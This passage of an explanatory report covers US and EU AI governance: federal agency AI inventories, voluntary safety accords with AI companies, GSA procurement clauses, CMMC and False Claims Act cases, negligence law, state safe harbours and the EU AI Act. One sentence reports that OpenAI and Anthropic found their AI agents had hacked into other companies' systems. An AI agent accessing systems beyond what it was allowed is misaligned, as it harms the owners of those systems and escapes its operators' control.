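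The VA's result is the most encouraging because it had by far the most high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. The Energy Department's result shows that an agency can meet the deadline by reclassifying uses. The two it reclassified were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. The new classification may well be correct if staff use them for ordinary office work, but the inventory doesn't give outsiders enough detail to tell.

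Agencies rarely used waivers, and they have little need for them when they can reclassify a use as not high-impact. The only waiver FedScoop described was for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned, and the Department of Energy had classed that tool as not high-impact anyway.

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, have since found further problems. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in its inventory, and in September 2026 its inspector general concluded that it needed to classify such uses better (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). The inspector general for tax administration found that the Internal Revenue Service inconsistently tracks its checks on data quality in high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

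DHS has attracted the most criticism. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the policy lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its prohibitions on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance.

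This power is broader than the one in M-25-21, which allows waivers only of the minimum practices and only for a specific application. DHS waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to waivers of the seven minimum practices. But M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses, so OMB's rules on reporting and yearly review may not apply when DHS waives one of its own prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that these waivers require no independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or expiry date.

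### Voluntary agreements with AI companies

M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI, but the administration has relied largely on voluntary agreements with the companies that develop the most capable models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements under which CAISI, NIST's centre for AI evaluation, can test models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

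Trump extended this approach on 2 June 2026 with an executive order creating a voluntary review of "covered frontier models" before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes the order as a return to earlier policy, because Trump had revoked the Biden order that placed duties on developers on his first day back in office. In early August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to settle how the review would work. The government did not publish the resulting framework.

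Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, wrote that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even though many details remain confidential. Some details may be worth hiding, such as test questions that developers could train their models to answer. But if the criteria are secret too, a buyer who learns that a model went through the review cannot tell what the model had to do or whether it could have failed.

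It is also unclear how free companies are to refuse a government review. In June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Its competitors may now feel that they have to accept a review.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text asks the companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", including evaluation by outsiders and independent oversight at board level (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws or regulations but is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super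 Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The companies signed after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. They agreed to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also agreed to have independent auditors assess whether their systems work as the designers intended. This would provide more outside checking than a company's own statement, but a model could work as its designers intended and still be unsafe for some of its users.

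The accord is not a voluntary consensus standard because company leaders agreed to it with the president at a closed-door lunch, without the openness, balance or appeals that A-119 requires. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name its members. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

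Neither the accord nor the confidential review replaces the testing that M-25-21 requires. If the benefits agency built its claims model on a language model that had passed the government's review, it would still need to test its own model on disability claims, because tests on hacking don't measure how long people with strong claims would wait.

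## How do standards bind companies that sell AI to the government?

No federal law requires a company to follow the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 before it sells AI to an agency, but a contract can. Once a supplier signs a contract that requires it to follow a named document, the agency can enforce that requirement like a term on price or delivery.

For example, the benefits agency's contract for its claims model could require error rates to be calculated under ISO/IEC TS 4213 and require the model to send no more than 5% of strong claims to the slow queue. If the model delayed 12% of strong claims, the agency could demand a fix, withhold payment or end the contract. Claimants generally could not enforce the limit, because they are not parties to the contract.

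How tightly a standard binds a contractor depends a good deal on the wording of the contract clause. A contractor that only has to "consider" TS 4213 has promised very little. The clause should also say which version of a document applies. A second version of the AI RMF is now in draft, so a contract that names only "the AI RMF" could leave the two sides arguing over which text they agreed to.

The agency also has no contract with the contractor's suppliers, such as the developer of a language model inside the product. It binds them through a "flowdown" requirement, which makes the main contractor put the same terms in its subcontracts.

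### What M-25-22 tells buyers to require

OMB issued memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), on the same day as M-25-21. It requires agencies, "to the greatest extent practicable", to test the products on offer before choosing one. The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts renewed after that date. It exempts common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally in its own work.

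Contracts must ensure compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must also let the agency evaluate the product regularly, for example every quarter. When the agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use test data it has defined itself. Vought adds that the data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the real cases. For the claims model, the test data could be a few hundred past claims that the contractor has never seen.

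An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead. The agency must then monitor the testing closely and, if practicable, obtain results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. The contract must also describe how the vendor tests its product. These terms are firmer than M-25-21's optional advice on testing purchased AI.

M-25-22 has weaker rules on how well a product must perform. It encourages agencies to define performance metrics and to make vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, but it doesn't require either. It also doesn't name any NIST or ISO/IEC standard or guideline. An agency could therefore sign a contract that allows quarterly testing but doesn't define a failing result.

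### Three versions of the GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use to buy goods and services. It wrote an AI clause, 552.239-7001, to implement M-25-22, as the law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*.

GSA published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026 and a revision on 17 June. The final text took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which lets GSA apply a policy before it completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers may also add the text to existing contracts.

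| | March draft | June revision | Text in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, unless they are part of a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Testing | The government may run its own benchmarks at any time and keep them secret | The same right | The government may run automated assessments and suspend use of the model at any time |
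| Disclosure | List all AI systems used within 30 days of the award; report changes that make outputs worse within 7 days | List all language models used within 120 days of starting work, unless the contract sets a date; same 7-day rule | Same 7-day rule; report material violations of the clause within 72 hours |
| References to NIST | Documentation "consistent with" the AI RMF, on request | Four supplier roles based on the AI RMF | The four role definitions are gone; a definition of open-source components cites NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls |

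The March draft cites no ISO/IEC standard, and neither Will nor the law firms that summarised the June revision mention one being cited in the later versions.

The current clause's narrower scope could leave out the claims model. If the contractor built it on a language model, the clause would apply to a purchase through GSA. If it is a conventional statistical model that sorts claims into two queues, the March draft would have covered it but the current clause would not, although its errors would harm claimants in the same way. M-25-22 applies in both cases.

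The March draft's reference to the AI RMF also required less than it appears to. GSA asked only for "existing commercial documentation", so a contractor could have submitted what it had already written for other customers. In June, GSA used the framework to sort suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the terms now also apply to subcontractors that handle government data and carry out AI design, development, deployment, or operation and monitoring. These categories of work come from an appendix to the AI RMF, and such vocabulary is the framework's clearest contribution to the clause so far.

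All three versions allow the government to test a contractor's product but do not require it to. The government may assess bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The first two versions let it keep its benchmarks secret, so a contractor might not have known what score would keep its product in use.

### What industry objected to

Companies objected to the March draft's ban on AI with any foreign components, and to a licence that would have let the government use a contractor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". In June, GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize" the use of models from US companies, and limited the licence to the work in the contract.

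The March draft also said that an AI system must not refuse requests because of its supplier's own policies. Law firms disagree about whether GSA removed that term in June. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) says it did, while *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists the term among the provisions that stayed.

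GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. Palantir asked it to withdraw the rule. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, said the flowdown terms were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish their models' trained parameters for others to download. Such a developer may never learn that a contractor has used its model. Nvidia argued that obligations should depend on who handles the data, not on who created the model. In the final text, GSA limited the flowdown to subcontractors that handle government data.

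Companies also won a limit on their liability. Under the March draft, a contractor that lost its contract for breaking the "unbiased AI principles" would have been liable for all reasonable costs of removing its system. The June revision added a cap but left the percentage blank, and the final text sets it at 25% of the affected order.

The principles come from an executive order of July 2025, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. GSA has cut most references to them from the clause. The contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Will (2026, *‘Hallelujah’*) that the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was. Although the clause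 no longer lists the principles, the government can still ask for documents and testing methods tied to them.

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. That ambiguity is a practical problem as well as a political one. A contractor can measure an error rate against known answers, but two officials could disagree about whether the same output is ideological.

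### The Pentagon's purchasing guidance

In a memo of 20 October 2026, John Tenaglia, the Department of Defense's head of contracting policy, reminded buyers that following the principles is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with the memo. One helps the office that needs the AI choose which transparency requirements to apply, another lists the documents for vendors to submit, and the third provides wording for the contract.

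The department must obtain enough information to judge whether a language model complies. Tenaglia acknowledges in the guidance that a reseller will usually know less than the model's developer, and lets each part of the department adapt the wording to the risk. Including the vendor's documents in the formal proposal gives the department a written record to hold the vendor to. But the executive order gives no method for measuring truthfulness or neutrality, so the documents may show what the vendor did but not whether its model complies.

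### How a NIST document became binding in cybersecurity

The department has been writing a NIST document into contracts for much longer. In June 2015, NIST published SP 800-171, which recommends security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings. The second revision, which the department still uses, has 110 requirements. Many are specific enough to check, such as the one requiring multifactor authentication, in which a password alone is not enough to log in.

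NIST cannot impose the requirements in SP 800-171 on companies, but the Department of Defense did so through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. The department relied on self-attestation, treating a bid as the company's representation that it would implement the requirements. It also allowed a company to leave some requirements unmet if the company had a written plan for meeting them.

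In 2019 the department's inspector general audited a small sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently have the required safeguards, including basic ones they had agreed to adopt. Some lacked multifactor authentication, allowed weak passwords or left known vulnerabilities unfixed. The sample was too small to show what share of all contractors fell short.

From November 2020, contractors bound by the clause had to file a score to be considered for new contracts. A company that meets every requirement scores 110. Most missed requirements subtract one, three or five points, and the lowest possible score is −203. Most companies still scored themselves, and the department set no minimum for winning a contract. In a 2022 Merrill Research survey of 300 contractors, 87% had scores below 70. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services and stood to gain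 from a poor result. In November 2023, a review by the inspector general of five audits since 2018 concluded that contracting officials had failed to set up processes to verify compliance.

By then the department had decided to require outside checks. It released the first version of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in January 2020 and simplified it in November 2021 after complaints about cost. The programme has three levels:

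| Level | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | The contractor or an independent assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | Level 2 plus 24 further requirements | An independent assessor for Level 2, then the government |

CMMC began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025, at first mainly requiring companies to assess themselves. The department scheduled independent certification to become a normal condition for many Level 2 contracts a year later, more than 11 years after NIST published SP 800-171.

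The department estimated that a Level 2 certification would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. These figures cover the assessment and yearly confirmations by a senior official, but exclude the safeguards themselves because contractors were already supposed to have them. The department expected about 77,000 companies to need this certification and the whole programme to cost roughly $4 billion a year.

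As with ISO/IEC 42001, the company being assessed chooses and pays the assessor. But the department controls the requirements and sets the pass mark. To get a conditional Level 2 certificate, a company must score at least 88 out of 110 points and meet certain requirements from the start. It then has 180 days to meet the rest.

A similar programme for AI would need requirements to certify companies against. Two assessors can check whether a company uses multifactor authentication and get the same answer. They might also agree on whether a company had "determined and documented" its risk tolerance, but they would learn only that the document exists.

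### What a false statement of compliance can cost

A company that misstates its compliance may also be liable under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Those who sue are often employees, who can see whether the company has the safeguards it describes.

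In October 2021 the Department of Justice announced that it would use the Act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. Three of the resulting settlements involve different kinds of misstatement.

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, scored itself 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The company paid $4.6 million in March 2025.

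Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in July 2022 to settle a claim by its former head of cybersecurity that it had misled the government about its compliance. He received $2.61 million. The company had argued that the government already knew it did not fully comply, but the judge let the case go to trial, and the two sides settled on the second day.

Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 in September 2025 after the Department of Justice alleged that it had reported a score of 98 for a "campus-wide" computer system that did not exist, while the contract work took place on other systems. An AI supplier could make a similar misstatement by presenting one product's certificate as though it covered another.

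All three cases settled, so no court ruled on liability. They still show that a contractor can pay millions of dollars over an incorrect number, and the government does not have to prove hackers stole anything.

### Could a claim to follow the AI RMF be false?

To win a case under the Act, the government or the whistleblower must show that a statement was false, that the company knew this or recklessly ignored it, and that the statement was material, meaning it could affect the decision to pay.

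A company's general claim to follow the AI RMF would be hard to disprove, because the company sets its own limits and there is no official score to recalculate. A false claim to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would be much easier to expose, because the certification body can confirm whether it issued one.

More specific statements about the AI RMF could support a case. Suppose the contractor for the claims model reports that it evaluated fairness under Measure 2.11 and documented the results. If it never ran a test, the report is false, no matter how general NIST's wording is. The report would also be false if it stated that the remaining risk was within the contractor's tolerance when the contractor's own files showed a limit of 5% and a result of 12%.

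Vague wording does not fully protect a company that believes its own statement is false. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that courts should look to what the company itself knew and believed. A company can't escape liability just because its lawyers later find a reasonable reading of the rule that would have made its statement true.

Claims that rest on judgement are harder to prove false. In *United States v. AseraCare* (2019), a case about hospice care, a federal appeals court held that a reasonable difference of opinion between doctors did not by itself make a claim false. A contractor could argue that the adequacy of its bias testing is also a matter of opinion. Another appeals court rejected this approach to medical opinions in 2020, so the result might depend on where the case is heard.

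Materiality could be an obstacle too. The Supreme Court called the test "demanding" in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) and said that full payment by a government that knows of a violation is strong evidence that the violation was not material. Under wording like that of GSA's March draft, a contractor would supply documentation consistent with the AI RMF only on request, so an agency that never asked for the documentation would have trouble arguing that it was material.

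An agency can avoid much of this difficulty when it writes the contract. The benefits agency could make payment depend on a signed statement of how many claims the contractor tested, which groups it compared and how many errors it found in each. The agency could then detect invented figures by checking the statement against the test records, much as the consultant checked MORSECORP's score.

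## What legal protection does following a standard give?

A company with no government contract can gain some legal protection by following a standard, though usually not much in the United States. A court may treat compliance as evidence of care, and Texas offers a narrow defence that refers to NIST's advice. The European Union gives the most protection, because its law presumes that a product meets the legal requirements if it meets an officially listed standard, but the AI standards meant to give this protection are late.

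### Negligence

A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm. Suppose a delivery company's robot hits a pedestrian in the rain and breaks her leg. The company tells the court that it follows the AI RMF, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and tests its robots the same way its competitors do.

The leading American case on this kind of defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have warned the captains to take shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, so courts "must in the end say what is required."

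American courts still generally treat following industry custom as evidence of reasonable care and departing from it as evidence of carelessness, but neither is conclusive. They usually treat voluntary standards the same way.

In a later tugboat case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand reasoned that a careful person takes a precaution when its cost (*B*) is less than the probability of the harm (*P*) times the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose a better rain sensor costs $50 per robot per year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious injury by one in 10,000. If such an injury costs $1 million on average, the sensor prevents $100 of expected harm for $50. On this reasoning, the company should have fitted the sensor even if no competitor did, though courts rarely have such exact figures.

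How much legal protection a standard gives also depends on what it covers. If a performance standard required robots to detect pedestrians in heavy rain, passing it would be strong evidence for the robot's manufacturer. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is weaker evidence because it covers the company's management processes, not the robot.

The paperwork can also hurt the company. Both documents call for written risk assessments, which the pedestrian's lawyer can usually obtain before trial. If an assessment showed that managers had accepted that the robot would miss one pedestrian in 500, the jury would probably hear about it. A company without an assessment would avoid that problem but would have trouble arguing that it had taken care.

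In some cases a judge may not let the jury hear that a product met a standard. Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude evidence that a scaffold met industry and government standards. The maker had to pay $2.5 million to a man who fell through it.

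### Deceptive claims of compliance

Following a standard gives a company little protection under consumer law, but falsely claiming to follow one can make it liable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Unlike the False Claims Act, which applies to claims for government money, this rule covers ordinary advertising.

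The FTC looks at the overall impression a claim gives, so a literally true statement can still be deceptive. Suppose a company that sells software for screening job applicants has a certificate that covers only its chatbot. If it puts "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" at the top of the page selling the screening software, customers may well think that auditors looked at how the company manages that software.

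Certifiers can make deceptive claims too. TRUSTe sold privacy seals for websites to display, and told the public that it rechecked each site every year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped the yearly check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The company agreed to pay $200,000.

In December 2024 the FTC brought a similar case over AI. It alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, lacked the evidence to claim that its software had no gender or racial bias. NIST had tested the company's algorithms and found that error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The FTC could rely on those measurements because the claim was specific. A company that says only that it is "guided by" the AI RMF gives the FTC much less to disprove.

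The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind, but it can obtain an order against repeating it, and breaking that order can cost the company more than $50,000 per violation. EU law is stricter about seals. Its rules on unfair commercial practices ban displaying a quality mark without authorisation, and the authorities don't have to show that the mark influenced anyone.

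### Bank supervision

Regulators inspect banks regularly, so official advice can affect banks even if it isn't law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its bulletin *Super Intelligence*, issued on 4 November 2026, announced a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use AI.

The framework has 16 components, including human oversight, data governance, testing, suppliers and internal audit. The OCC groups them under six "pillars": purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The framework is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents, since earlier OCC guidance covers other models.

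Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple the technology is. For example, a basic rules-based program that can move customers' money may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If a lending model makes bad loans, the bank should manage them as credit risk.

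The OCC's framework mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. A bank breaks no rule by ignoring any of the 16 components, and following them all gives it no defence if its AI discriminates against borrowers.

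Still, examiners can criticise unsafe practices, and the OCC can order a bank to change them. A bank that prepares an answer on each component of the framework will probably have an easier inspection. This gives the framework some practical force. But the OCC expects to update it regularly and asks examiners to adapt it to each bank, so examiners could react differently to two banks with the same paperwork.

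### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects or favours a party that followed a named standard. Texas and Colorado both wrote NIST's work into safe harbours, but only the Texas rule remains.

| | Texas, 2025 | Colorado, 2024 | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents named | NIST's Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework | The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | None |
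| Required level | "Substantially complies" | "In compliance" | Not applicable |
| What else the company had to do | Discover the violation through an internal review | Discover the violation in one of three ways, and cure it | Not applicable |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Never implemented | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans certain uses of AI, such as developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection*. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have cured to $200,000 for one it could not, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

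A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through someone's feedback, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review route requires the company to comply substantially with NIST's profile or another recognised framework. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* also attaches this condition to a "risk review".

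Following the NIST profile adds fairly little legal protection. If the screening company finds a violation by testing its software, it can use the defence whether or not it followed the profile. Any company also has 60 days to fix a violation after the attorney general notifies it, and the attorney general cannot sue if the company does so and documents the fix. The law also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise.

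The ban on discrimination is also narrow because it requires intent, which unequal results alone do not prove. A company whose software rejects far more women than men may therefore not have violated it. A company that intended to discriminate would have little need for an internal review to discover this, although a review might expose an employee who secretly did so.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required an organisation using high-risk AI to assess impacts every year and to run a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. If the organisation met these and its other duties, the law presumed that it had taken reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

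The act had a separate defence for companies that discovered and cured a violation. For this defence, the Colorado General Assembly joined the two documents with "and", so a company relying on them had to comply with both. The company also had to prove that it qualified. The defence applied only to cases brought by the attorney general, so it would not have helped an employer sued by a rejected applicant under other discrimination law.

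Colorado never put the act into practice. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the attorney general had also confirmed he would not enforce it that summer. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and Europe's own delay.

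Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not mention NIST or ISO. It covers technology that materially influences decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits. Companies must notify people that they use it. After an unfavourable decision, people can ask for a human review, but only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must consider the relevant evidence rather than simply default to the system's output. The act states that complying with it is no defence under any other law.

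The new act may still change before anyone relies on it. A pending lawsuit by x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on 6 October and said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that such a statement doesn't bind the office later, and asked for at least 12 months to comply. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the act's starting date.

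### What could "substantially complies" mean?

Courts usually take substantial compliance to mean meeting the essential requirements despite minor lapses. That test works for a law that requires a form with ten signatures, but it is much harder to apply to NIST's Generative AI Profile, which suggests about 200 actions and doesn't mark any as essential.

One company might carry out 180 of the actions NIST suggests but never test for bias. Another might carry out only 60, including thorough tests for every serious risk its product poses. A Texas court could reasonably favour the first because it did more of what NIST suggests, or the second because it probably did more to protect people.

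A court might count the actions a company took, ask whether the company dealt with the risks that mattered most, or accept any serious and documented effort. The second approach best fits NIST's advice that organisations choose what suits their needs. The court would then have to decide which risks mattered, probably with help from expert witnesses. The attorney general will often decide first, because nobody else can bring a case under the act.

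A company could try to avoid the problem by relying on ISO/IEC 42001 as "another" recognised framework. An auditor would already have checked the company against definite requirements, and it could easily show a judge the certificate. The vague wording could therefore encourage companies to buy certificates even where testing their products would protect people better.

Both states also referred to the newest version of NIST's text. When NIST finishes revising its profile, the condition for the Texas defence will change without a vote in the legislature, and companies will have no automatic transition period. Colorado's 2024 act let the attorney general write rules for its defence, so he could have specified what compliance meant. The Texas defence leaves that question to the courts.

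### The EU's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI in broad terms. A provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The act doesn't give a figure for accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail.

Under Article 40, a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A standard becomes harmonised when a European standards body writes it at the European Commission's request and the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

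This benefit is much stronger than the one in Texas. The AI Act treats job screening as high-risk but lets a supplier of screening software assess its own product before selling it. A supplier that uses a harmonised standard can follow a known text, and an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. Otherwise, the supplier must work out what "appropriate" accuracy means and be ready to defend its answer. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking the requirements is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

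The benefit is even larger for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Providers must pay an independent body to assess these systems unless they fully apply harmonised standards, in which case they may do the assessment themselves.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it with evidence. Under Article 82, an authority can also demand changes to a system that complies with the act but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

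CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, was supposed to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025 but missed the deadline. In October 2025, prEN 18286 on quality management became the first draft to reach public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC also decided that month to let some drafts skip the final vote, hoping to publish them by the end of 2026. This target was too late for the high-risk requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026.

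The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing to postpone the requirements until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Goodwin notes that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 on a delay. Companies gained time mainly because the standards were not ready.

Europe's standards bodies have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but adoption doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Although listing the standard could have saved the EU time, the Commission's advisers thought the existing international standards did not fit the act. The Commission's Joint Research Centre explained in 2024 that harmonised standards must address risks to people's health, safety and rights, apply to individual AI systems and be specific enough to check.

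ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't do this well, because it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept and which of its AI systems to include. JTC 21 therefore began its own standard on quality management. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate doesn't give it a presumption of conformity.

### Access to standards that have become part of the law

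If a standard has legal effects, people need to be able to read it. The EU's Court of Justice has addressed this in two rulings, both in cases involving ordinary products.

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder had used crushed rock under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that made it swell and crack the floors. The builder's contract dispute with the supplier depended partly on a harmonised standard for such rock, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether it could interpret the standard. The EU court said it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the *Official Journal*, even though a private body wrote it.

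The court also held that the presumption of the rock's fitness for use did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the supplier had sold goods of proper quality. By the same reasoning, following a harmonised AI standard might satisfy a regulator without settling a customer's claim for breach of contract.

The second case began when Public.Resource.Org, an American charity that publishes laws and standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards on toys and nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had to release the standards because the public interest in reading the law outweighed those commercial interests.

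That ruling should help anyone affected by a future JTC 21 standard, such as a job applicant who wants to know how a supplier should have tested its software. The ruling doesn't make every ISO text free. ISO and IEC fund their work by selling standards, and in late 2024 they sued the Commission over its release of harmonised standards containing their material. If they lose income from sales, they may be less willing to let the EU build on their texts.

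In the United States, a standard usually becomes law through "incorporation by reference", in which a regulation requires people to follow a standard but names it instead of reprinting it. Federal law requires the standard to be "reasonably available" to those it affects, but it doesn't have to be free.

Public.Resource.Org bought many such standards and posted them online. ASTM, which writes standards for materials and products, and two other standards bodies sued it in 2013. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), a federal appeals court in Washington held that posting standards incorporated into law, free of charge, was fair use under copyright law. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

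In the EU, a person can demand a copy of a harmonised standard from the Commission. In the United States, a charity may post a standard that has been incorporated into law, but nobody has to, so access can depend on whether a volunteer has bought a copy. Under Colorado's 2024 act, compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 would have been part of a defence, but residents would have had to buy the standard to see what the defence involved.

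### What Congress might make mandatory

Federal AI standards remain voluntary for most companies, and three proposals made in 2026 would change that to very different degrees.

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | Who would set the limits | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Publish a safety framework, if they are large developers of frontier AI | The developer | Discussion draft, June |
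| Bill to authorise CAISI | Nothing | Nobody | Passed a House committee, June |
| Cantwell framework | Meet NIST standards and undergo tests and audits, if they develop frontier AI | NIST | Principles without bill text, October |

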